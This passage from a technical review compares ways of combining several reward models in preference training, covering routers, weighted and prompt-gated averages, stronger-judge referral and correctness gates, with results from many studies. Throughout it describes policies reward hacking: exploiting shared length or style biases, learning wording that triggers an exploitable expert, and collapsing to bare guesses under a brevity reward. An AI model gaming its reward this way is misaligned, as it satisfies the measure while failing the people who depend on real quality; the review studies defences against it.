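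The first argument depends on the other reward models disagreeing with the poor one. If all of them overrate padding, trying another model makes no difference. Exploration also becomes rarer as the posterior distributions narrow. As for the second argument, a reward model can be consistent but wrong. One that always prefers the longer response is easy for a policy to learn from, and the resulting low loss would count in that reward model's favour.

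Wu and Lu's final benchmark scores show that BayesianRouter produced better policies under the conditions tested, but not whether it delays overoptimisation or lets the policy train for longer before quality falls. They did not plot learned reward against reference reward as the policy moved away from its starting point. A router has no single learned reward to plot, but they could have tracked the average score from each of the four reward models alongside an independent reference. Training was also limited to one pass through the prompts with LoRA, and responses were capped at 256 tokens, which left little room for padding.

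One way to avoid relying on the policy's own preferences is to use a stronger judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a fast reward model for most pairs and sent the uncertain ones to a large language model that reasons before it decides. On reward-model benchmarks, this worked significantly better than sending the same number of pairs at random, and it also improved policies trained by reinforcement learning. The judge can correct errors shared by a whole set of small reward models, unless it makes the same errors. But pairs that the reward model gets wrong with low uncertainty are never sent to the judge.

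### Weighting reference models in DPO

In DPO, the reference model π_ref is usually the policy's own starting point. A related experiment in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) instead used seven reference models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to train a policy with 0.5 billion, and compared offline and online weights for them. One of the paper's two ways of combining the reference models computes the DPO loss separately for each and takes a weighted sum.

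An earlier method sets the weights for each training pair in proportion to

|log π_k(y⁺ | x) − log π_k(y⁻ | x)|

where π_k is reference model k. The absolute value means that a reference model gets a large weight for being confident, even if it favours the rejected response. Wu and Echarghaoui tested four alternatives on two preference datasets:

| Weights | How they are set | When |
|---|---|---|
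| Validation confidence | Average confidence on held-out pairs | Before training |
| Validation accuracy | Share of held-out pairs ranked correctly | Before training |
| Recent confidence | Confidence on the previous batch | During training |
| Thompson sampling | One reference model per batch, rewarded if validation accuracy rises | During training |

All four beat the earlier method on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. On UltraFeedback, which has longer responses, the earlier method and the recent-confidence weights failed because of numerical errors. The weights based on validation accuracy did best on both datasets, followed by Thompson sampling. Confidence was a poor basis for the weights because Phi-3, the most confident reference model, received most of the weight but was often wrong.

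A single reference model was usually better than any weighting. On SafeRLHF, ordinary DPO beat every weighted method for six of the seven choices of reference model. On UltraFeedback, only the weights based on validation accuracy did better than the single models, and that lead was uncertain given the error bars. Those weights were close to equal.

Wu and Echarghaoui had expected Thompson sampling to perform best. Its reward came from labelled validation pairs, so unlike BayesianRouter, it did not reward agreement with the policy. But this reward was very noisy. In at least roughly 30–40% of batches, validation accuracy did not change after a training step. By the end, the estimated value of each reference model had little relation to how well the policy performed when trained with that model alone (rank correlations between −0.14 and 0.28).

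The small number of steps explains much of this. Training on SafeRLHF used 5,000 pairs in batches of 50, which gives 100 steps, or about 14 for each reference model. Thompson sampling started from a prior equivalent to at least ten observations. After 14 more, the standard deviation of an estimated success rate near one half is still about 0.10, too large to separate reference models of similar value. The best reference model may also change as the policy learns, which would make old observations less useful.

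Reference models limit how far the policy moves, while the labels supply most of the information about quality, so weighting reference models well may matter less than weighting reward models well. The experiment was also small, with three to five random samples of each dataset, and it measured accuracy on fixed pairs. Still, it shows a difficulty for any method that chooses reward models online. The training loss is available for every pair, but it mainly measures agreement with the policy. Held-out labels measure quality more closely, but the effect of a single training step is hard to detect with them, because an improvement of 0.1 percentage points on a validation set of 1,000 pairs is a change in one pair.

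## Experiments with weighted averages and prompt-dependent gates

The alternative to a router is to keep every reward model and weight their scores. The first question, before making the weights depend on the prompt, is whether estimated weights of any kind beat equal ones. In the few experiments that compared them, the estimated weights often did no better.

### Six rules on the same responses

Afrin and Shihab ran the most controlled comparison. SmolLM2, a small language model with 360 million parameters, wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Five judge models scored the answers, and an exact check showed which were right. Afrin and Shihab used 120 of the problems to fit the rules that needed fitting, and the table gives results on another 120. CARE is the method of Zhao and colleagues that treats the strongest hidden factor in the scores as quality.

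| Rule | Problems on which it selected a right answer |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Covariance-based weights | 13 |

At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 44 of the 120 problems, but every rule chose a wrong answer on most of those 44. No rule differed reliably from the plain mean. For the covariance-based weights, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.7 to +4.2 percentage points. A gain of 4 points would be large compared with the mean's 10% success rate, so the results do not establish that the rules are equally good.

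The rules differed more clearly in how much they overstated the quality of the selected answer. On the judges' common scale, the best single judge overstated it by 0.104 more than the mean did. Only the covariance-based weights did no worse than the mean. Their overstatement was 0.018 lower, but the interval for that difference included zero. Using five judges instead of one had a more reliable effect than any choice of weights, raising the share of right answers by 2.8 percentage points and reducing the overstatement by 0.107.

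These results come from one task and one generator, which solved 3% of the items. With 32 candidates, the KL distance is at most 2.5 nats. The problems were all of one kind, which left little room for prompt-dependent weights to help.

An earlier experiment by Afrin and Shihab with two generators suggests that less inflated scores do not guarantee much better choices. Going from one judge to four reduced score inflation by 33% for one generator and 46% for the other, but the shortfall from the best available response fell by only 10% and 16%. Some of these changes may be due to the particular judges they added, since they tested only one panel of four.

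### Weights from validation data and from GPT-4

*BaseReward* combined two reward models that take both images and text as input, one built on Qwen2.5-VL and one on InternVL3. The researchers derived constant weights from 1,000 validation examples, using either each model's accuracy or its confidence, measured as the average gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected responses. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on two groups of benchmarks.

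| Method | Images and text | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL alone | 81.0 | 74.8 |
| InternVL3 alone | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Weights from accuracy | 81.2 | 77.6 |
| Weights from confidence | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| Plain average | 82.6 | 80.7 |
| Plain average with a third, text-only model | 82.6 | 82.7 |

The plain average beat both sets of weights on every benchmark. One possible reason is that the validation examples came from the training datasets, which favours whichever model fits those datasets more closely. Confidence also depends on the scale of a model's scores, so a model with inflated scores gets more weight.

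On text, InternVL3 alone scored 0.4 points higher than the plain average, so a rule that used InternVL3 for text and the average for images would gain that much on text. The rule would only need to check whether the prompt contained an image. The last row of the table already varies the weights this way. The third model cannot read images, so its weight is zero on prompts with images and one third on text. However, the 2-point gain on text may come just from having another good model.

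Weights did seem to help in image inpainting, which fills in a masked part of a picture. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had nine reward models rank 16 candidate images for each prompt. They averaged the ranks and used the best and worst images as a training pair for DPO. Using ranks removes differences in offset and scale between the reward models. In the weighted version, they weighted each reward model in proportion to the score GPT-4 gave a policy trained with that model alone. With weighting, GPT-4's score for the final policy rose from 83.05 to 83.48 for one image model, BrushNet, and from 87.61 to 89.19 for another, FLUX.1 Fill.

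GPT-4 supplied both the weights and the final scores, so the evaluation was not independent. The weights were also almost equal. On the main benchmark, GPT-4's scores for the nine BrushNet policies ranged from 78.9 to 82.7, which gives weights between 10.9% and 11.4%. For FLUX.1 Fill, all nine were between 11.0% and 11.2%. Weights this close to one ninth can do little more than break ties, so variation between training runs more likely explains the gain. Dropping the weakest reward model and weighting the other eight equally did about as well, with scores of 83.66 and 88.97. Yuan and colleagues warn that their weighting may make reward hacking worse.

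Their study is more informative about the reward models' biases. HPSv2 favoured bright, detailed and vivid images, while PickScore favoured dim, simple and muted ones. BrushNet already produced vivid images, and GPT-4 preferred its output after training with PickScore (82.7 against 79.9 with HPSv2). FLUX.1 Fill produced plainer images and did slightly better with HPSv2 (84.7 against 84.2 with PickScore). The better reward model therefore depended on the policy, which weights based only on the prompt cannot take into account.

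### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists who combine forecasts have often found that a simple average does as well as weights estimated to be optimal, or better, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. Estimation noise explains much of it. The true optimal weights cannot do worse than equal weights, but a developer has only estimates of them, and their errors add to the error of the combined score.

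A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Let V_equal be the error variance under equal weights and V_best the variance under the best weights. The developer estimates the weights of K reward models by least squares from N responses of known quality. Because the weights sum to one, there are K − 1 free numbers to estimate, and each adds about V_best/N to the variance:

variance with estimated weights ≈ V_best · (1 + (K − 1)/N)

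Estimated weights therefore beat equal weights only if

N > (K − 1) · V_best / (V_equal − V_best)

In the earlier example of two near-duplicates and one independent model, the variances were 0.533 and 0.487, so estimated weights need more than about 21 responses. That figure assumes exact measurements of quality. If the measurements have a noise variance of 4, V_best in the numerator becomes V_best + 4, and the requirement rises to about 195 responses. A preference label carries even less information, because it records only which of two responses an annotator chose.

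Weights that vary by prompt need much more data. If the developer fits separate weights for C categories, each category has only N/C responses, so the added variance is about C times as large. In the earlier example, two of the three reward models have a length bias on half the prompts. Even with unlimited data, weights chosen per prompt reduce the error variance there by only 7%, from 0.50 with the best fixed weights to 0.47. If the prompts fall into twenty categories, ten of them with the bias, separate weights outperform fitted constant weights only after about 530 responses of known quality, or about 5,100 with the noisy measurements.

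Partial pooling, as in the hierarchical stacking of Yao and colleagues, reduces the data needed. Their method estimates the common average towards which it shrinks the weights. A more cautious version would fix μ_k at zero for every model, so that the weights stayed nearly equal unless the data gave strong evidence against it. Neither version helps when the labels cover only ordinary responses and the policy now produces other kinds.

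### When estimated weights win

The inequality also shows where estimated weights should work well. If the members differ greatly in quality, V_equal is far above V_best, and a few hundred examples are enough. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, tested such a case. Their method samples n responses from one language model and selects among them with probability proportional to

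exp(Σ ω_i · s_i(x, y) − s₁(x, y))

Here s_i is the score from member i, either a reward model's score or a language model's log probability for the response. The last term corrects for the fact that the first model generated the responses. The weights ω_i can be negative and need not sum to one. The researchers chose them to maximise average true reward on 200 calibration problems and used the same weights for every prompt.

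On GSM8K, the members were four small language models. Phi-3.5 solved 81.5% of the problems alone, while the others solved between 43.7% and 63.6%. The calibrated weights generally selected more correct answers than the sum of the four scores did, and their accuracy rose more steadily as n increased to 200 (4.3 nats). But when Phi-3.5 wrote the responses, all the methods scored within a few points of each other. The table shows the calibrated weights.

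| Model that wrote the responses | Gemma 3 | Qwen2 | Qwen3 | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −0.04 | 2.55 | 10.2 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2 | −9.44 | −2.36 | 1.94 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3 | −3.55 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| Phi-3.5 | 4.65 | 6.81 | 6.12 | 8.82 |

With the same members and task, Phi-3.5 had 73% of the total weight when Gemma wrote the responses and 33% when Phi-3.5 wrote them. Noise from calibrating on 200 problems could explain some of the change. But the first version of *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* points out that the best weights also depend on how the members' scores correlate, and these correlations can change with the model that writes the responses. Weights fitted before policy training may so be out of date by the end of training.

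*JudgePanel* (2026) updates weights during training, although for a different reason. It combines four reward components and gives more weight to those still far from their targets. These weights beat fixed ones in one test. They change from step to step but are the same for every prompt.

Negative weights make it possible to remove a bias that non-negative weights can only reduce. Suppose two reward models have loadings of 1 and 0.5 on a length bias. With non-negative weights that sum to one, the combined loading is at least 0.5. Weights of −1 and 2 also sum to one, and they bring it to zero:

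−1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0

However, the negative weight increases noise. If the models' independent errors each have variance 1, the combined variance is 1 + 4 = 5, compared with 0.5 for equal weights. An error with the same loading in both models still passes through in full. The policy could also exploit the negative weight by writing responses that the first model underrates.

Wang and colleagues showed that negative weights can help on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. They built an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could control. When its accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight, and overall accuracy improved again. A reward model that is wrong more often than chance still helps to rule out answers, but calibration could not have detected that its preferences needed reversing without the correct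 answers in the calibration data.

### Gates that read the input

ArmoRM, which Haoxiang Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an early example of a prompt-dependent average. One language model scores each response on 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small gate turns the prompt into weights on these scores. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and kept the language model fixed. The reward has the form Σ w_k(x) · r_k(x, y), where each r_k is an attribute score rather than a separately trained reward model. Like the heads in Ahmed and colleagues' reward model, the attribute scores share features, so they can also share errors.

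Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, credit ArmoRM and similar designs with representing complex preferences better, but object that routing adds to the cost of scoring. The objection applies less to ArmoRM, whose gate is small compared with the language model. It applies more to the mixture-of-experts design that Fu and Xue tested. They copied the feed-forward layers of a reward model into eight experts, one of which is always active. For each token, a router chooses a few of the other experts and sets their weights. The output of a layer is

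α · FFN₀(u) + (1 − α) · Σ π_e(u) · FFN_e(u)

where u is the layer's input for that token, FFN₀ the expert that is always active, α its fixed weight, and π_e(u) the router's weight for expert e. After training, Fu and Xue replaced the experts in each layer with a single network whose parameters are a weighted average of theirs. The weights in this average are α for the first expert and each other expert's average router weight. The merged model therefore no longer adapts its weights to the input, which makes it a useful comparison for the routed one.

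They trained policies against both versions with PPO and no KL penalty, and used a reward model based on Llama 3 8B as the reference. With four or six routed experts, the merged version consistently reached a higher reference reward than the routed version. The two had been similarly accurate on fixed pairs:

| Reward model (1.1 billion parameters) | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
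| Ordinary | 51.2% | 44.6% | 52.2% |
| Mean of four | 57.1% | 55.0% | 51.4% |
| Routed, six experts | 57.4% | 56.2% | 60.2% |
| Merged, six experts | 58.4% | 57.6% | 60.8% |

This result supports the earlier argument that concentrating weight on a few members makes their errors easier to exploit. Here the policy may also influence the weights, because the router reads the response as well as the prompt. The policy could learn wording that activates an expert whose errors it can exploit. A gate that reads only the prompt would not have this weakness, so the result is stronger evidence against routing by response than against prompt-conditioned weights.

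Fu and Xue also compared the merged model with ensembles of four reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The merged model reached a higher reference reward than the ensembles, whether their scores were combined by the mean, the minimum or the mean with a variance penalty. In direct comparisons with the mean ensemble, judged by GPT-4.1 nano, the difference was small. The policy trained with the six-expert merged model won 22.0% of comparisons, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. With four experts, it won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The paper plots the routed model and the ensembles separately and does not compare them directly.

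The reward models in this study were weak. The ordinary model's 44.6% on helpfulness is worse than guessing, and another ordinary model, based on Qwen2.5, scored 38.6% on harmlessness. The first two tests contain 500 pairs each, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the accuracies don't show whether the routed model is better than the merged one. The difference in reference reward is stronger evidence, but it comes from a single base model.

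Each weighting method in the experiments described so far produces a single estimate of the weights, not a Bayesian posterior that would express uncertainty about them. The covariance-based weights minimise an estimated variance, those of Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino maximise reward on calibration data, and the gates minimise a training loss.

A limited search of preprints found no direct test of Bayesian prompt-conditioned averaging against a fixed ensemble under increasing optimisation. Qiao and colleagues' process reward models use Bayesian weights that vary with the input, but their best-of-n test stops at n = 16. Fu and Xue compared adaptive with fixed weights under much stronger optimisation pressure, but their weights are not Bayesian and depend on the response.

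### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Adding more reward models that share a bias does not remove that bias. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as such an ensemble grows, the trained policy converges to the one that suits the biased average reward. Correcting the bias requires evidence from outside the ensemble, which a developer can supply separately for each input.

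Xu and colleagues, who send uncertain pairs to a reasoning model, start with a reward model that reads two responses together and predicts the difference in quality. This avoids the free constant C(x), which would otherwise make it unclear what uncertainty in a single score means. The model's uncertainty about a pair is

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is a vector that represents the pair, Σ is the approximate posterior covariance of the final layer's parameters, and λ is a scaling factor. Pairs that differ from the training data have a large u. This Bayesian calculation is similar to the Laplace approximation described earlier, but it determines when to consult the judge and does not set weights.

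If u exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the responses and picks a winner or declares a tie. The training algorithm gives a response a large positive gap for a win, a large negative gap for a loss and a gap of zero for a tie. It then averages each response's gaps against the others to get the advantage used in the policy update.

The next table compares this rule with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The RM-Bench benchmark tests whether reward models can ignore differences in style.

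| Share of pairs sent | RewardBench, uncertain pairs | RewardBench, random pairs | RM-Bench, uncertain pairs | RM-Bench, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 9–11% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24–27% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 43–44% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The hardest part of RM-Bench shows why a judge can succeed where new weights would fail. It consists of pairs in which the worse response has the more appealing style. Xu and colleagues' reward model chose correctly on 44.9% of these pairs, and Skywork, a leading reward model from another developer, on 46.6%. When both models are wrong about a pair, no non-negative weighting of their scores can correct the error. DeepSeek-R1, the judge, chose correctly on 78.9%, so it was much less biased towards style.

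Sending 44% of RM-Bench pairs to the judge raised accuracy on this hardest part from 44.9% to 65.3%. Much of the remaining gap to 78.9% comes from pairs that the reward model got wrong without being especially uncertain. Like the Laplace variance, u is low for bad habits that annotators often rewarded. A developer could also send a small random sample to the judge. This would correct few of these errors directly, but the developer would learn how common they were and get labels for retraining the reward model.

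The gains in policy training were small. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge and 29.8% when the judge handled the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs. Sending the judge a random 17.5% of pairs gave 28.5%. On AlpacaEval, the corresponding length-corrected rates were 25.4%, 26.5% and 26.0%. Xu and colleagues trained for one pass through about 20,000 prompts and did not include a fixed ensemble. Their experiment supports consulting a better judge on selected pairs, but it does not test the method under prolonged optimisation.

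### Gating rewards on a trusted check

Where an exact check exists, it can veto a response that the reward models overrate. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied such a veto in training that rewards both correctness and another property, such as brevity. Their rewards measure different goals, whereas the members of an ensemble all estimate the same quality. The gate they propose would work for an ensemble too. With a trusted reward R_T as the anchor and one auxiliary reward R_A, it gives

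R = R_T · (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

When λ = 1, a correct, brief answer earns 1, a correct but long answer earns 0.5, and a wrong answer earns 0 regardless of length. Under equal weights, a brief wrong answer would earn 0.5, the same as a long correct one.

The table shows the percentage of held-out problems that a trained policy solved at least once in four attempts. In the last two columns, the auxiliary reward imitates a faulty grader by giving credit for negative answers, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer.

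| Reward used in training | Brevity, Qwen3 1.7B | Brevity, Qwen3 4B | Negative answers, Qwen3 1.7B | Negative answers, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Equal weights | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 61.6 |
| Gated | 45.3 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

With equal weights and a reward for brevity, both policies ended up giving bare guesses about nine tokens long. The gated policies kept most of their accuracy while shortening their responses by 33% and 44%.

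A weight of 0.1 on the auxiliary reward protected the larger model from the faulty grader but not the smaller one. This is partly because the training algorithm computes each response's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of its group and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong and one of them earns 0.1 for a negative answer. The mean reward is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so that response's advantage is 0.0875/0.033 = 2.65. An auxiliary reward of 1 would give the same advantage. On problems that the policy cannot yet solve, reducing the weight therefore has no effect unless it is reduced to zero.

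Li and colleagues also propose a way to choose the anchor. They train a separate policy on each reward for 300 steps and select the reward that moves its policy least from the starting point, measured by KL distance per token. In their main tests, training on the auxiliary reward moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as training on correctness, so the method chose correctness every time. But the auxiliary rewards in these tests had obvious shortcuts. A learned reward model with a subtler bias might move its policy only a little, so low drift does not guarantee that a reward measures true quality.

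Suppose every reward model in an ensemble makes the same error, scoring a wrong solution 0.9 and a correct one 0.6. Any weights that sum to one will rank the wrong solution higher. With the ensemble's score as R_A, the exact check as R_T and λ = 1, the gated reward is 0 for the wrong solution and 0.8 for the correct one. The gate corrects the ranking because the check contains information that the ensemble's scores do not.

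The correction covers only errors that the check can detect. A flawed proof with the right final answer passes a check of the answer, so the ensemble's shared error again affects how it ranks against other solutions. Open-ended prompts usually have no exact check, and a learned reward model used as the anchor would have its own errors.
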